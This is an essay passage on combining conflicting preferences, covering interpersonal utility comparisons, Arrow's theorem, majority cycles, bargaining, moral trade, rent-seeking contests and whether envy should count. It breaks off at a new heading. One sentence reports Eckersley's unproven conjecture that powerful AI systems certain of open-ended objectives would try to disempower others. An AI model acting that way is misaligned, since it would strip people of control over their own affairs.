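Expensive tastes already cast doubt on giving everyone the same range. Another problem is that the result can depend on options that nobody will choose. Suppose the city could also move both applicants to another town. Ana dreads this, so missing the flat is now halfway up her scale, while Ben thinks moving would be no worse than missing the flat.

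| Outcome | Ana, scaled | Ben, scaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets the flat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben gets the flat | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both move away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ben now gets the flat, although neither he nor Ana feels any differently about it. Ana loses it because she has more to fear from something else.

### Can anyone make these comparisons?

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that nobody can observe whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, and that economists who claim to know are expressing their own values. Arrow took a similar view. Someone who holds this view can still choose weights, but has to present them as a moral or political decision.

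Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replied that we make such comparisons all the time, as when someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert asks which friend would enjoy it most. In his account, people's utilities differ because of their genes, education and experience, and the same psychological laws connect these causes to satisfaction in everybody. We know little about those laws, so we will make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but this doesn't make our judgments meaningless. In his 1955 paper, he adds an inductive argument that if two people are alike in every observable respect, we have no reason to suppose that one gets more satisfaction from the same income.

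Harsanyi admitted that the method has limits. If people claim to love an esoteric form of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy, he may be unable to tell whether they enjoy it greatly or are deceiving themselves. He thought few public decisions depend on such cases. That may be too optimistic about conflicts over religion or the value of wild places, where the two sides often find each other's concerns just as hard to understand.

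To make the comparison, Harsanyi asked us to imagine being in another person's position with that person's tastes, and then to judge which position we would rather have. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, finds two flaws in this. Ben may be unable to imagine himself fully in Ana's position, because anyone who acquired some of her attributes would no longer be Ben. He might also prefer her position for moral reasons unrelated to how well her life goes. Adler replaces empathy with sympathy, so that an observer ranks lives out of care for the people who live them. He allows these observers to disagree, which seems right, but they may then be unable to settle a close case.

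Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends a more direct measure, which the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in the nineteenth century. Its unit is the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, and everyone's units count equally. If missing the flat would take Ana down ten noticeable steps and Ben down six, Ana gets it. This would answer the sceptic if the steps really were equal. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, on this measure, someone who notices finer gradations gains more from the same improvement in income. That person would therefore count for more.

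Harsanyi's theorem can't settle the dispute. The philosopher John Broome thought it presupposes interpersonal comparisons, and Richard Jeffrey thought we could derive them from a social ranking we judge fair. Harsanyi himself held that anyone who obeys his axioms must act as if comparing utilities, much as a consistent gambler must act as if assigning probabilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Jacob Nebel that the theorem neither assumes such comparisons nor implies them. This seems the best reading, because the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and a planner who chose them by drawing lots would satisfy it.

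Many decisions need only rough comparisons. Amartya Sen argued that we can call the burning of Rome an overall loss even if Nero enjoyed it, because no sensible weighting would let his pleasure outweigh everyone else's suffering. In the shared flat, too, any ratio of weights from two thirds to one and a half gives the same answer. The decision is harder when people want exact opposites and have similar stakes, because we would need a precise comparison to know which stake is larger.

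Sen also objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem may not measure well-being. They come from choices between gambles, so they partly reflect attitudes to risk. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount his charge that the theorem is therefore hardly relevant to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while a person with 10 and a person with 0 have about 3.2. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, but the equal division ranks higher under the theorem. So a conflict that is zero-sum in well-being need not be zero-sum in utility, and the combined preference may clearly rank one option highest.

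### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked what society can do with rankings alone, without any measure of how strongly people feel. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite group of two or more people. Arrow wanted a rule that always produces a complete and transitive ranking and meets four conditions:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. If everyone strictly prefers X to Y, society ranks X above Y.
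3. Society's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank X and Y, whatever they think about other options.
4. Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences society follows on every pair, whatever the others want.

He proved that no such rule exists.

This theorem does not rule out a combined ranking for two people who disagree about everything. If the rule only has to work for pairs of people with exactly opposite rankings, society can rank all the options as tied. This ranking is consistent, the second condition never applies because the two never agree, and the verdict on X and Y ignores other options. Neither person is a dictator. The conditions are so weak when the two never agree that ranking the options alphabetically would also satisfy them.

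Problems arise when people agree about some things and disagree about others. Suppose Ana ranks the options X, Y, Z and Ben ranks them Z, X, Y. Both prefer X to Y, so society must too. If society ranks Z level with X or higher, then Z is also above Y, and society has sided with Ben on Y and Z. Otherwise X is above Z, and society has sided with Ana on X and Z. Society therefore has to take one person's side on at least one disputed pair, and by the third condition it must take that person's side whenever the two disagree about that pair in the same way.

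If Ana's preference prevails over Ben's on one pair of options, it must prevail on others too. Suppose society ranks X above Z whenever Ana prefers X and Ben prefers Z. Add an option W, and suppose Ana ranks the options X, Z, W while Ben ranks them Z, W, X. Society ranks X above Z because Ana prevails on that pair, and Z above W because both agree. It must therefore rank X above W, although Ben disagrees. Repeating this kind of argument shows that Ana prevails on every pair, which makes her a dictator.

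Sen showed that knowing how strongly each person feels doesn't remove the impossibility if people report utilities on separate scales that we can't compare. A common scale does remove it, because society can then add up the utilities. The totals for X and Y don't depend on any third option, so adding also meets the third condition. The 0-to-1 scaling above broke that condition because the possibility of moving away changed the scale.

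### Dividing nine units by majority vote

A vote between three people can produce an incoherent combined preference even when each cares only about their own share. Suppose they must divide nine units of a good, and the proposals are as follows.

| Division | First person | Second person | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Z | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

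The second and third people do better under Y than under X, so Y wins a vote between the two. Z beats Y with the votes of the first and third people, and X beats Z with the votes of the first and second. This is a majority cycle like the one over the valley.

If the group votes on two divisions and then puts the winner against the third, the division that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can decide the result. The group can also waste resources. Suppose every change of division takes 0.1 units from each person's savings. Each member of a majority gains at least 1 unit from every change, so the majority votes for it. After three votes the group is back at X and everyone is 0.3 units poorer. The incoherence itself causes this loss, which adds to any loss from sharing a limited good.

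If the group adds up utilities instead, and each unit is worth the same to everybody, all three divisions total 9, so the group is indifferent between them and has no reason to pay to move from one to another. But it also has no reason to pick one over the others, and each leaves somebody with nothing.

Cycles in real elections seem fairly uncommon. In 2014, the political scientist Adrian Van Deemen reviewed studies of 265 elections and found cycles in 25 of them, about 9 per cent. Voters usually share some outlook that makes their rankings overlap. Majority rule works much worse when three selfish people divide a fixed sum, because two of them can always gain by taking something from the third. Even an equal split of 3 units each would lose to one that gave two people 4 and the third 1.

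### Should an AI have a single utility function?

In a paper subtitled "why your AGI should not have a utility function", Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, drew a practical conclusion from impossibility theorems. He argued that an AI making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective that ranks all outcomes. He set Arrow's theorem aside, saying that it depends on being unable to compare people's preferences and on the need to stop them from lying, neither of which may apply to an AI. (The first point is right. The second describes a different result, since Arrow's theorem assumes that everyone's ranking is already known.)

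Eckersley relied instead on theorems from population ethics, which compare groups of different sizes. One begins with a very happy population. If we add people whose lives are barely worth living, and make everyone else slightly happier, the result seems no worse. It still seems no worse if we then even out welfare at a level slightly above the newcomers'. The result is an enormous population whose lives are all barely worth living, and it ranks above the very happy one. But most people think some very happy population is at least as good as any population like that. These judgments form a cycle, so no consistent ranking can respect them all.

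He thought that learning values from human feedback wouldn't help, because the people giving feedback have the same conflicting intuitions. He also thought it irresponsible to build in a choice about which intuition to abandon when there is so little consensus. He proposed making the AI's objective uncertain. It could treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to rank, or assign probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance that one outcome is better. He proved that some uncertainty is unavoidable, because if $n$ judgments form a cycle, the AI must give at least one of them a probability of $1/n$ or more of being wrong.

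The population cycle depends on adding people, so it doesn't apply to Ana and Ben. When the same people exist in every outcome and their utilities are on a common scale, a weighted sum ranks all the outcomes without a cycle. This holds even when their preferences are exact opposites, and adding up the nine units doesn't produce a cycle either. So conflict within a fixed group doesn't rule out a single utility function.

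The majority votes over the nine units form a cycle, and Eckersley's bound applies to them. An AI that tries to respect all three verdicts must give at least one of them a probability of one third or more of being wrong. It would reach this minimum by giving the three people's rankings equal probability, since exactly two of the three agree with each verdict. But a designer can also conclude that majority verdicts were a poor guide.

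Eckersley's proposal fits uncertainty about interpersonal weights much better. Suppose an AI doesn't know whether Ben's stake is larger or smaller than Ana's. It could follow the rule of ranking one outcome above another only if every plausible set of weights agrees. It would then prefer sharing the flat, worth 6 to each of them, to tossing a coin, worth 5 to each, but it would leave the question open when their preferences are exactly opposed. Leaving it open is different from being indifferent, because an AI that was indifferent about who gets the flat would choose Ana if a lamp were added to her offer. The lamp shouldn't settle the matter for an AI that can't compare their stakes.

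An AI that is unsure of the weights but maximises expected social utility behaves exactly like one that is certain of the average weights, so uncertainty only makes a difference if the AI responds to it in some other way. Eckersley's suggestions include asking for human supervision and doing nothing. He doesn't regard any of them as ideal, and doing nothing often favours whoever already has the flat.

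He also conjectured that powerful systems that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while uncertain systems will be more tolerant. He didn't prove this, but the case of two people with exactly opposite preferences gives some reason to take it seriously. In that case, a system confident that one person's preferences weigh even slightly more would side with that person in every dispute.

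A broader challenge targets the axioms Harsanyi imposed on society. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that rational agents need not obey expected utility theory, and that some human values may be impossible to measure against each other. If this is right, an AI could reasonably leave some conflicts unranked. That would weaken the case for requiring a single utility function, but a weighted sum is still coherent.

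### Which complaint applies?

The earlier complaints about combining preferences were that there may be no ranking, and that a ranking may give no guidance or be unfair to those who lose. The examples divide as follows.

| Case | Consistent ranking? | Guidance? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact opposites, equal weights | Yes | No, everything ties | One person's gain is the other's loss |
| Exact opposites, unequal weights | Yes | Yes | The person with less weight loses every dispute |
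| Flat worth 6 each if shared, similar weights | Yes | Yes, share it | Each gives up the chance of 10 |
| Nine units, majority vote | No | Only through the agenda | Somebody loses 5 at each step |
| Nine units, equal weights | Yes | No, all three tie | Somebody gets nothing |

Arrow's theorem belongs under "no ranking", but only for rules that use no common scale and must handle every combination of preferences. The dispute over interpersonal comparison belongs mainly under "no guidance", because someone who rejects such comparisons can still write down a coherent weighted sum but can't justify the weights.

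Someone loses under every option, whether or not the combined ranking is consistent, and comparing people's gains and losses more accurately wouldn't change that. If we learned for certain that the flat is worth 10 to Ana and 6 to Ben, we would know that giving it to Ana does more good, but Ben would still be 6 worse off than if he had got it.

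## What does game theory say conflict costs?

Ana and Ben can't both have the flat, so one of them has to go without. If they both hire lawyers to contest the decision, each also loses money they could have kept. Game theory, the study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do, helps to separate losses that somebody must bear from losses that everybody could have avoided.

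### When an agreement gains nothing

Two people playing a zero-sum game lose nothing as a pair, because whatever one loses, the other gains. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every such game with finitely many moves has a value, which is the average result that one player can guarantee herself and the other can prevent her from exceeding.

Suppose Ana now wins 3 points from Ben in Matching Pennies if both coins show heads. She still wins 1 if both show tails and loses 1 if the coins differ. If Ben can predict her, he will always show the opposite side, so she should choose at random. If she shows heads one time in three, she averages $\tfrac13 \times 3 - \tfrac23 \times 1 = \tfrac13$ of a point when Ben shows heads and $-\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 = \tfrac13$ when he shows tails. She therefore averages a third of a point whatever Ben does. Ben can keep her from averaging more by showing heads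 one time in three himself.

In general, let $A$ be the table of Ana's winnings, and let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which she and Ben choose their moves. Von Neumann's minimax theorem is

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{\top}Ay \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{\top}Ay .$$

The left side is the most Ana can guarantee herself, and the right side is the lowest average Ben can hold her to. A contract wouldn't help them, because Ana won't accept less than the third of a point she can get anyway, and Ben won't agree to give her more.

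The same is true of any two people whose preferences are opposed over gambles as well as plain outcomes, because their payoffs can be rescaled to make the conflict zero-sum. Khan and colleagues proved this in 2024. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou had already proved it for games with finitely many moves in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009), where they complained that others had asserted it without proof.

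One of their proofs, which needs little algebra, starts with a table of Ana's gains and a table of Ben's losses, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The cell where Ana gains most must be the cell where Ben loses most, since otherwise some move between cells would hurt one of them without helping the other. Both tables therefore have a 1 in the same cell, and for the same reason they have a 0 in the same cell.

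Suppose the tables differ somewhere else, and pick the cell where they differ most. Some random mixture of moves that sometimes lands on Ana's best cell gives her the same average payoff as the cell we picked. Ben must also be indifferent between the mixture and that cell, or he could gain without her losing anything. So the average difference between the tables over the mixture equals the largest difference anywhere. This is impossible, because the difference is zero in Ana's best cell. The tables must therefore be identical.

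This makes exact opposition a rather special case. If Ana values sharing the flat at 6 out of 10, as before, her conflict with Ben is zero-sum only if he values sharing at exactly 4. If he values it at 5, both prefer sharing to a lottery that gives Ana the flat 55 per cent of the time. If he values it at 3, sharing is worse for both than a lottery that gives her the flat 65 per cent of the time. Adler and colleagues call the weaker kind of opposition, which covers only plain outcomes, "of no interest". But this kind matters a lot to anyone trying to settle disputes, because people who look like total opponents may still be able to make a deal.

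When only two outcomes are possible and two people prefer different ones, their interests are completely opposed. Two families competing for one school place have nothing to negotiate if nothing else in their lives can change. But something else usually can, even if it is only how much money each has. Suppose Ana wants to hold a party that is worth £10 to her, and Ben wants it cancelled because the lost sleep would be as bad for him as losing £30. If Ben pays Ana £20 to cancel, each of them is £10 better off than if the party had gone ahead.

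### A shared part and an opposed part

Most conflicts between two people therefore mix opposed interests with common ones. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, separate the two. They assume that people value outcomes in money and can pay each other, which game theorists call transferable utility. If $A$ and $B$ are the tables of the two players' payoffs, then

$$(A,B)=\left(\frac{A+B}{2},\frac{A+B}{2}\right)+\left(\frac{A-B}{2},\frac{B-A}{2}\right).$$

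In the first part, the players always receive equal payoffs, so they want the same outcome. The second part is a zero-sum game over who gets more.

Suppose Ana runs a café underneath Ben's flat. She can close early or stay open late, and he can keep quiet or play the drums. His drumming drives away some of her customers, and her late opening ruins his evening whether he drums or not. The payoffs are in hundreds of pounds a month.

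| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Shared part | Opposed part (Ana's side) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes early, quiet | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Closes early, drums | 0 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Open late, quiet | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Open late, drums | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The best they can do in the shared part is 4 each. In the opposed part, Ana can guarantee herself 2 by staying open late, and Ben can hold her to 2 by drumming. Kalai and Kalai's solution adds the two results, which gives Ana $4+2=6$ and Ben $4-2=2$. They can reach these payoffs if Ana stays open late and pays Ben 2 to keep quiet, or if she closes early and he pays her 2.

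Without an agreement, Ana earns more by staying open late whatever Ben does. If he responds by drumming, she gets 4 and he gets nothing. Together they would get 4 less than they could by agreeing, and the solution splits that 4 equally.

But Ben gets his 2 only because he can drum. If he had no drums, the same formula would give Ana 8 and him nothing, so he earns £200 a month from an instrument he would gain nothing by playing. One of Kalai and Kalai's axioms, that giving someone an extra option must never lower their payoff, requires this kind of result. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, argue that an arbitrator should naturally want to reward people for revealing their options, or at least not punish them. This is sensible if the options already exist, but less attractive if it encourages Ben to buy drums.

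That paper's own example shows how much people can lose without an agreement. Two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200, and split the customers if they choose the same place. The first makes $3 per customer and the second $1. Each earns more at the beach wherever the other goes, so both go there and make $300 and $100. If the second went to the airport, they would make $600 and $80, which is $280 more in total. She won't go there to earn only $80, but she will if the first vendor also pays her $160. They then make $440 and $240, so each gains $140.

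If the vendors can make a binding agreement but can't pay each other, they could toss a coin each day for the beach, which is the result of maximising the Nash product, a standard bargaining rule. On average they then make $420 and $140. The coin toss recovers $160 of the $280 they were losing, but they still lose the other $120 because they can't pay each other. John Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten proposed different solutions to such games, but these solutions all give the same answer when the players can pay each other.

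All this depends on measuring utility in money, which counts a pound equally whoever has it. Many people would reject that interpersonal comparison if Ana were rich and Ben poor. The method also assumes that people don't mind risk and will keep their agreements.

Private information causes more trouble. Kalai and Kalai's method can handle two vendors with different weather forecasts, because everyone can check the weather afterwards, but it doesn't cover someone's satisfaction from owning a work of art, which nobody else can check. A planner combining people's preferences deals mostly with information that others can't check. For example, if Ben expects Ana to pay him for his lost sleep, he has a reason to exaggerate how badly he sleeps.

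The minimax value used for the opposed part exists only for two players. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) defines a value that agrees with Kalai and Kalai's when there are two players, but conflict across a whole city can't be described simply as one person's advantage over another.

### Settling two disputes at once

People can also reach agreements without money, by combining disputes. Suppose Ana and Ben share a house, and either can veto a change. Ana wants a dog, which would make Ben sneeze. Ben wants to turn the spare room into a studio, which would leave Ana nowhere to put her guests.

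| Change | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | +10 | −4 |
| Studio | −3 | +9 |
| Both | +7 | +5 |

Ana and Ben each veto the other's plan if they decide on one change at a time, but both gain if they decide on the two changes together. This is a Pareto improvement, so nobody has to compare Ana's units with Ben's.

This bundle works because each of them cares more about their own plan than about stopping the other's. If the dog made Ben worse off by 12, he would refuse the bundle. Whether the bundle works also depends on the baseline. If Ana owned the house, she could get the dog and refuse the studio, leaving her with 10 instead of 7.

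In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord applies the same idea to people who disagree about right and wrong. He imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice in return for a change they think is worth much more.

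Two people can trade even if they take opposite sides on the same issue. In Ord's other example, a supporter of gun rights and a supporter of gun control each plan to give $1,000 to their own side's campaign. If the donations would cancel out, both would prefer to send the $2,000 to a charity they both like, such as Oxfam.

The swap can be worthwhile even if the donations don't cancel out exactly. Suppose each donor believes their own side uses money twice as effectively as the other. Each then sees the two campaign donations together as worth a net $500 to their own side. They should still swap if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

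### Would opponents accept such a deal?

In 2024, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc asked 2,244 Americans whether they would accept a deal like this. Each imagined having $100 to give to a political cause and meeting someone who planned to give $100 to the other side. A mutual friend suggested that both give the money to a charity instead, such as a children's hospital. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025), Pelc reports that 86.2 per cent would accept when the donations were for political parties, and 73 per cent when they were for campaigns on abortion.

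Nobody gave up any real money, so the true figures might be lower. People with strong views, who are the most likely to donate, still favoured the deal on average, but less than people with weaker views did (6.48 compared with 7.16 on a scale from 0 to 10). In a separate part of the experiment, some respondents first read about how members of Congress trade votes. This made them less willing to accept the deal, although Pelc had expected it to make the deal seem more normal.

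When Pelc asked about their main concern, 305 of the 1,122 people offered the party deal said they didn't trust Taylor to keep it, and only 44 said they would be betraying their beliefs. In the abortion version, the numbers were 256 and 140.

Pelc's model helps to explain the distrust. Suppose a donor gives $d$ of her $100 to her party and her opponent gives $e$ of his to the other party, and the rest goes to public parks. Let $\gamma$ be the strength of her partisan feeling and $\alpha$ the value to her of a dollar spent on parks. Her utility is

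$$u=\gamma d-\gamma e+\alpha(200-d-e).$$

If both give everything to their parties, she gets 0. If both keep the deal, she gets $200\alpha$, however partisan she is. But if she secretly gives her $100 to her party while he keeps the deal, she gets $100\gamma+100\alpha$. Cheating is therefore better for her whenever $\gamma$ is larger than $\alpha$. In this model, the more partisan she is, the more she gains by cheating.

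Ord suggests that both sides could hand over deposits and lose them if they cheat. Deposits work less well for what he calls counterfactual trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway, but Paul himself may not be sure whether he would have.

In 2012 the law professor Eric Zolt created Repledge, a website to match donations to opposing parties and send the money to charities, but it never carried out any swaps. Ord presumes that legal uncertainty stopped it, whereas Pelc reports that the regulator eventually approved the site but the site lacked funds.

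Pelc also argues that political polarisation leaves people with less to trade. Paul can easily give up meat because he has no strong views about it. If diet, guns, religion and the environment all come to mark which party someone belongs to, opponents will find fewer issues that one of them cares about and the other doesn't.

Groups competing for control of many things may have more to trade than groups competing for one. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups with different values can often expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. Suppose dam-builders and conservationists disagree over two valleys. The steep valley could supply 80 per cent of the electricity the builders want, and the marshy one contains 80 per cent of the wildlife the conservationists want to protect. If they fight and each side has an even chance of winning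 both valleys, each can expect to get 50 per cent of what it wants. If each takes the valley it cares about more, both get 80 per cent.

Even a weak group can gain from such a deal. If the builders have a 95 per cent chance of winning both valleys, they won't accept the steep one alone. But they would do slightly better with the steep valley and four fifths of the marsh, which gives them 96 per cent of what they want. The conservationists would then get 16 per cent instead of the 5 per cent they could expect from fighting. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* makes this point in general terms: compromise can give each side more of what it wants than its share of power. (The case is harder with a hostile party, who may want to be paid for doing less harm.)

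### Fighting over a fixed prize

Sometimes there is nothing to bundle, and two rivals simply want the same prize. Suppose a contract is worth 100 to whoever wins it. The economist Gordon Tullock described a contest in which each rival's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending, and nobody gets their money back. If Ana spends $x$ and Ben spends $y$, she can expect

$$100\,\frac{x}{x+y}-x.$$

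Spending a little more raises her chance of winning, and it is worthwhile until $100y/(x+y)^2$, her expected gain per extra unit spent, falls to 1. Ben faces the same tradeoff, so both spend 25. With $n$ equal rivals, each spends $100(n-1)/n^2$.

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spent | Each expects after costs | Each expects from a free lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

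With ten rivals, the contest uses up 90 per cent of the prize's value. A lottery with the same odds would let them all keep their money. The prize is fixed, but the contest isn't zero-sum, because every rival would be better off if they all spent less.

They can't do this through restraint alone. If Ben commits to spending only 1, Ana's best response is to spend 9. She then wins nine times out of ten and can expect 81 after costs, while Ben can expect only 9. They need something that binds them both, such as a landlord who draws names from a hat and ignores anything the applicants send.

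Ana and Ben also need to agree roughly on the odds. Suppose each would spend 25 and thinks this gives them a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each expects 45 from the contest, so both still prefer an even lottery, which is worth 50. They will both refuse the lottery if each is more than 75 per cent confident of winning. The cost of fighting therefore lets them accept the lottery despite some overconfidence, whereas if the alternative were a free game of chess, any overconfidence on both sides would make them refuse it.

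Effort put into a contest can have benefits besides winning. A student who works harder to beat others to a university place also learns something. Ord notes that opposing campaigns may leave the public better informed, though they may also make politics more partisan. The greater these other benefits are, the less rivals could save by settling.

Better tools don't necessarily reduce the waste. Suppose AI assistants make every pound that Ana and Ben spend on their applications twice as effective. Their chances still depend only on their shares of the total, so each still spends 25 pounds. An assistant that helped them agree to a lottery instead would leave both better off.

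### Threats and the word "zero-sum"

Fighting hurts both sides, so people can also threaten a fight to get what they want. Ana's threat against Ben makes sense only if both of them would rather he gave in than have her carry it out. In a strictly competitive game, such as a zero-sum game, two people never share a preference like this. For example, a chess player who can safely take her opponent's queen just takes it, instead of threatening to take it unless he gives her a pawn.

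In the café example, Ben can threaten to drum unless Ana pays him, and both of them prefer the deal worth 6 and 2 to the fight worth 4 and 0. But once she has opened late without paying, drumming gains him nothing, so she may not believe him. In his classic work on bargaining, Thomas Schelling explored how people can make such threats believable, for example by committing themselves in advance. But if both sides commit to incompatible demands, they get the outcome that neither wanted.

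A dispute over pay is zero-sum once the two sides have agreed to keep working, because every extra pound for the staff then comes out of the owners' profits. But if the staff can strike or the owners can lock them out, both sides can lose, so they share an interest in avoiding that. Anyone who threatens to strike is therefore not treating the dispute as zero-sum, even if they call it that.

In everyday argument, "zero-sum" may mean only that a prize is fixed, or that someone has to lose. Neither claim shows that people have nothing to gain from an agreement. *Zero sum is a misnomer* points out that even in a true zero-sum game, the only property that doesn't depend on how utilities are scaled is that the outcomes lie on a line of negative slope. "Negative-sum" and "positive-sum" are no more informative about what to do. If we add 100 to everyone's payoff in every outcome, a negative-sum game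 may become positive-sum, but each person still has the same reasons to choose one move over another.

With more than two people, even a true zero-sum game needn't set everyone against everyone else. In the earlier votes over nine units, any two people could gain by teaming up against the third. In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, Cai, Candogan and colleagues found that in one family of zero-sum games with many players, a player may get different payoffs in different equilibria, meaning outcomes where nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had also shown that any game becomes zero-sum if we add an imaginary player who loses whatever the others gain in total. So knowing that a game is zero-sum is little help in deciding how a large group should settle its conflicts.

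In AI research, "zero-sum" can describe a training method. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods in which two versions of a language model compete for human approval. If people prefer one version's answers 70 per cent of the time, they prefer the other's 30 per cent of the time, so one version gains what the other loses. This would be true even if all the judges agreed with one another, so it doesn't show whether people's own interests conflict.

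A real conflict becomes zero-sum if people care only about rank or relative income. In the café example, Ana is 4 ahead of Ben whether they agree or fight, so if they cared only about the gap, neither would value the extra £400 a month that the agreement brings.

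## Should a wish for another person's loss count?

If Ana minds how far Ben is ahead of her, part of his gain is her loss, and anyone who adds up their utilities has to decide whether to include that part. The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes up the problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which is about machines that serve human preferences. He separates a person's own wellbeing from her feelings about how others are doing. Let $w_A$ be Ana's wellbeing and $w_B$ Ben's. If $C$ measures how much she cares about him, $E$ her envy and $P$ her pride, her utility is

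$$U_A = w_A + C\,w_B - E\,(w_B - w_A) + P\,(w_A - w_B),$$

which is the same as

$$U_A = (1+E+P)\,w_A + (C-E-P)\,w_B .$$

If envy and pride together exceed caring, Ana is better off when Ben is worse off, even if nothing else in her life changes. Suppose $C = 0.1$ and $E = P = 0.2$. Then $U_A = 1.4\,w_A - 0.3\,w_B$, and she would give up one unit of her own wellbeing to cost Ben five. (Some people really do pay to make others worse off, as the money-burning experiments in Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* illustrate.)

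If Ben feels the same way about Ana, the total is $1.1\,(w_A + w_B)$. Envy and pride cancel because Ana's lead over Ben is the negative of his lead over her. A planner who adds up their utilities will therefore make the same decisions as if neither felt envy.

But suppose that only Ana has these feelings, so that Ben's utility is just $w_B$. The total is $1.4\,w_A + 0.7\,w_B$. Because Ana resents Ben, the planner treats one unit for her as worth two for him. If she had cared about him and felt no envy or pride, the total would have been $w_A + 1.1\,w_B$, and the planner would have slightly favoured Ben. Counting everyone's feelings therefore gives envious people more weight and kind people less.

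The size of the reward depends on the scale. If we rescale Ana's utility so that her own wellbeing has a weight of 1, as in the earlier model of relative income, the total is about $w_A + 0.79\,w_B$. A unit of her wellbeing then counts about 1.3 times as much as a unit of Ben's, rather than twice as much, but Ben's wellbeing counts for less than hers on either scale.

Ben could do much worse if many people disliked him. Suppose 200 people each have a slight grudge against him, so that every unit of his wellbeing lowers each of their utilities by 0.01. His wellbeing then has a weight of $1 - 200 \times 0.01 = -1$ in the total, so the planner values taking a unit of wellbeing from him as much as giving a unit to anyone else.

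In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell makes satisfying human preferences a machine's only objective, so he must address which preferences to include. TurnTrout, an AI researcher who wrote about the book, read Russell as suggesting that machines might give less weight to motives such as envy, partly because everyone wants positional goods.

### Reasons to leave it out

John Harsanyi, whose theorem implies that society should add up people's utilities, didn't want to count all their preferences. He thought only a person's own preferences can determine what is good for that person, but he distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. Counting only true preferences already removes some ill will. If Ben wants Ana's project to fail only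 because he wrongly thinks she stole his idea, his true preferences don't include its failure.

Some malice remains after the correction, and Harsanyi excluded that too, along with sadism, envy and resentment. He argued that our moral duties to others come from goodwill and sympathy. Goodwill towards Ben may oblige us to help him find a flat, but it can't oblige us to help him hurt Ana out of spite. Ben still belongs to the moral community, Harsanyi wrote, but "not with his whole personality". This argument applies however many people hold a grudge, so the 200 grudges get no weight, and Ben's wellbeing has a weight of 1 again.

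This is a good reason not to help Ben hurt Ana, but it less clearly applies to cases where nobody has to help. Suppose Ana's business fails for reasons nobody could have prevented, and the news puts Ben in a good mood for a week. Someone who thinks all happiness is good, whatever its source, will say his good mood makes the outcome slightly better. Harsanyi noted that another utilitarian, J. J. C. Smart, disagreed with him about excluding antisocial preferences.

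The economist Yew-Kwang Ng would count Ben's good mood but not his wish. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, distinguishes being happy or unhappy at how others are doing from a concern for their welfare that doesn't affect one's own happiness. He would leave out that concern, because Ana's welfare is already in the total and adding other people's concern for it would count it more than once. This doesn't protect Ana completely, because if her success would make 200 people truly miserable, their misery counts and might outweigh her happiness.

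Ronald Dworkin objected to counting any external preferences, including kind ones. Suppose Ana and Ben both need the same flat, which is worth 10 to each of them. Ten neighbours gain nothing either way, but they like Ana, and each has a preference of strength 1 that she get it. If the housing office counts these preferences, Ana wins 20 to 10. In Dworkin's view, this counts her interests twice, once through her own preference and again through her neighbours' affection. He thought utilitarianism was attractive because it treats people as equals, and it stops doing so if Ben's chance of a home depends on how many people like him. The result would be the same if the neighbours preferred Ana because they despised Ben's religion.

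One could reply that nothing has been counted twice, because each neighbour has one preference and the office counts it once. Ignoring that preference would mean that the neighbours count for less than Ana and Ben. Whether this reply is right seems to depend on the office's aim. The neighbours' affection just repeats Ana's stake if the aim is to make people's lives go well, but it counts as their own say if the aim is to give everybody one. Dworkin's argument therefore seems much stronger for allocating flats than for electing a mayor.

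### Filtering what goes in or what comes out

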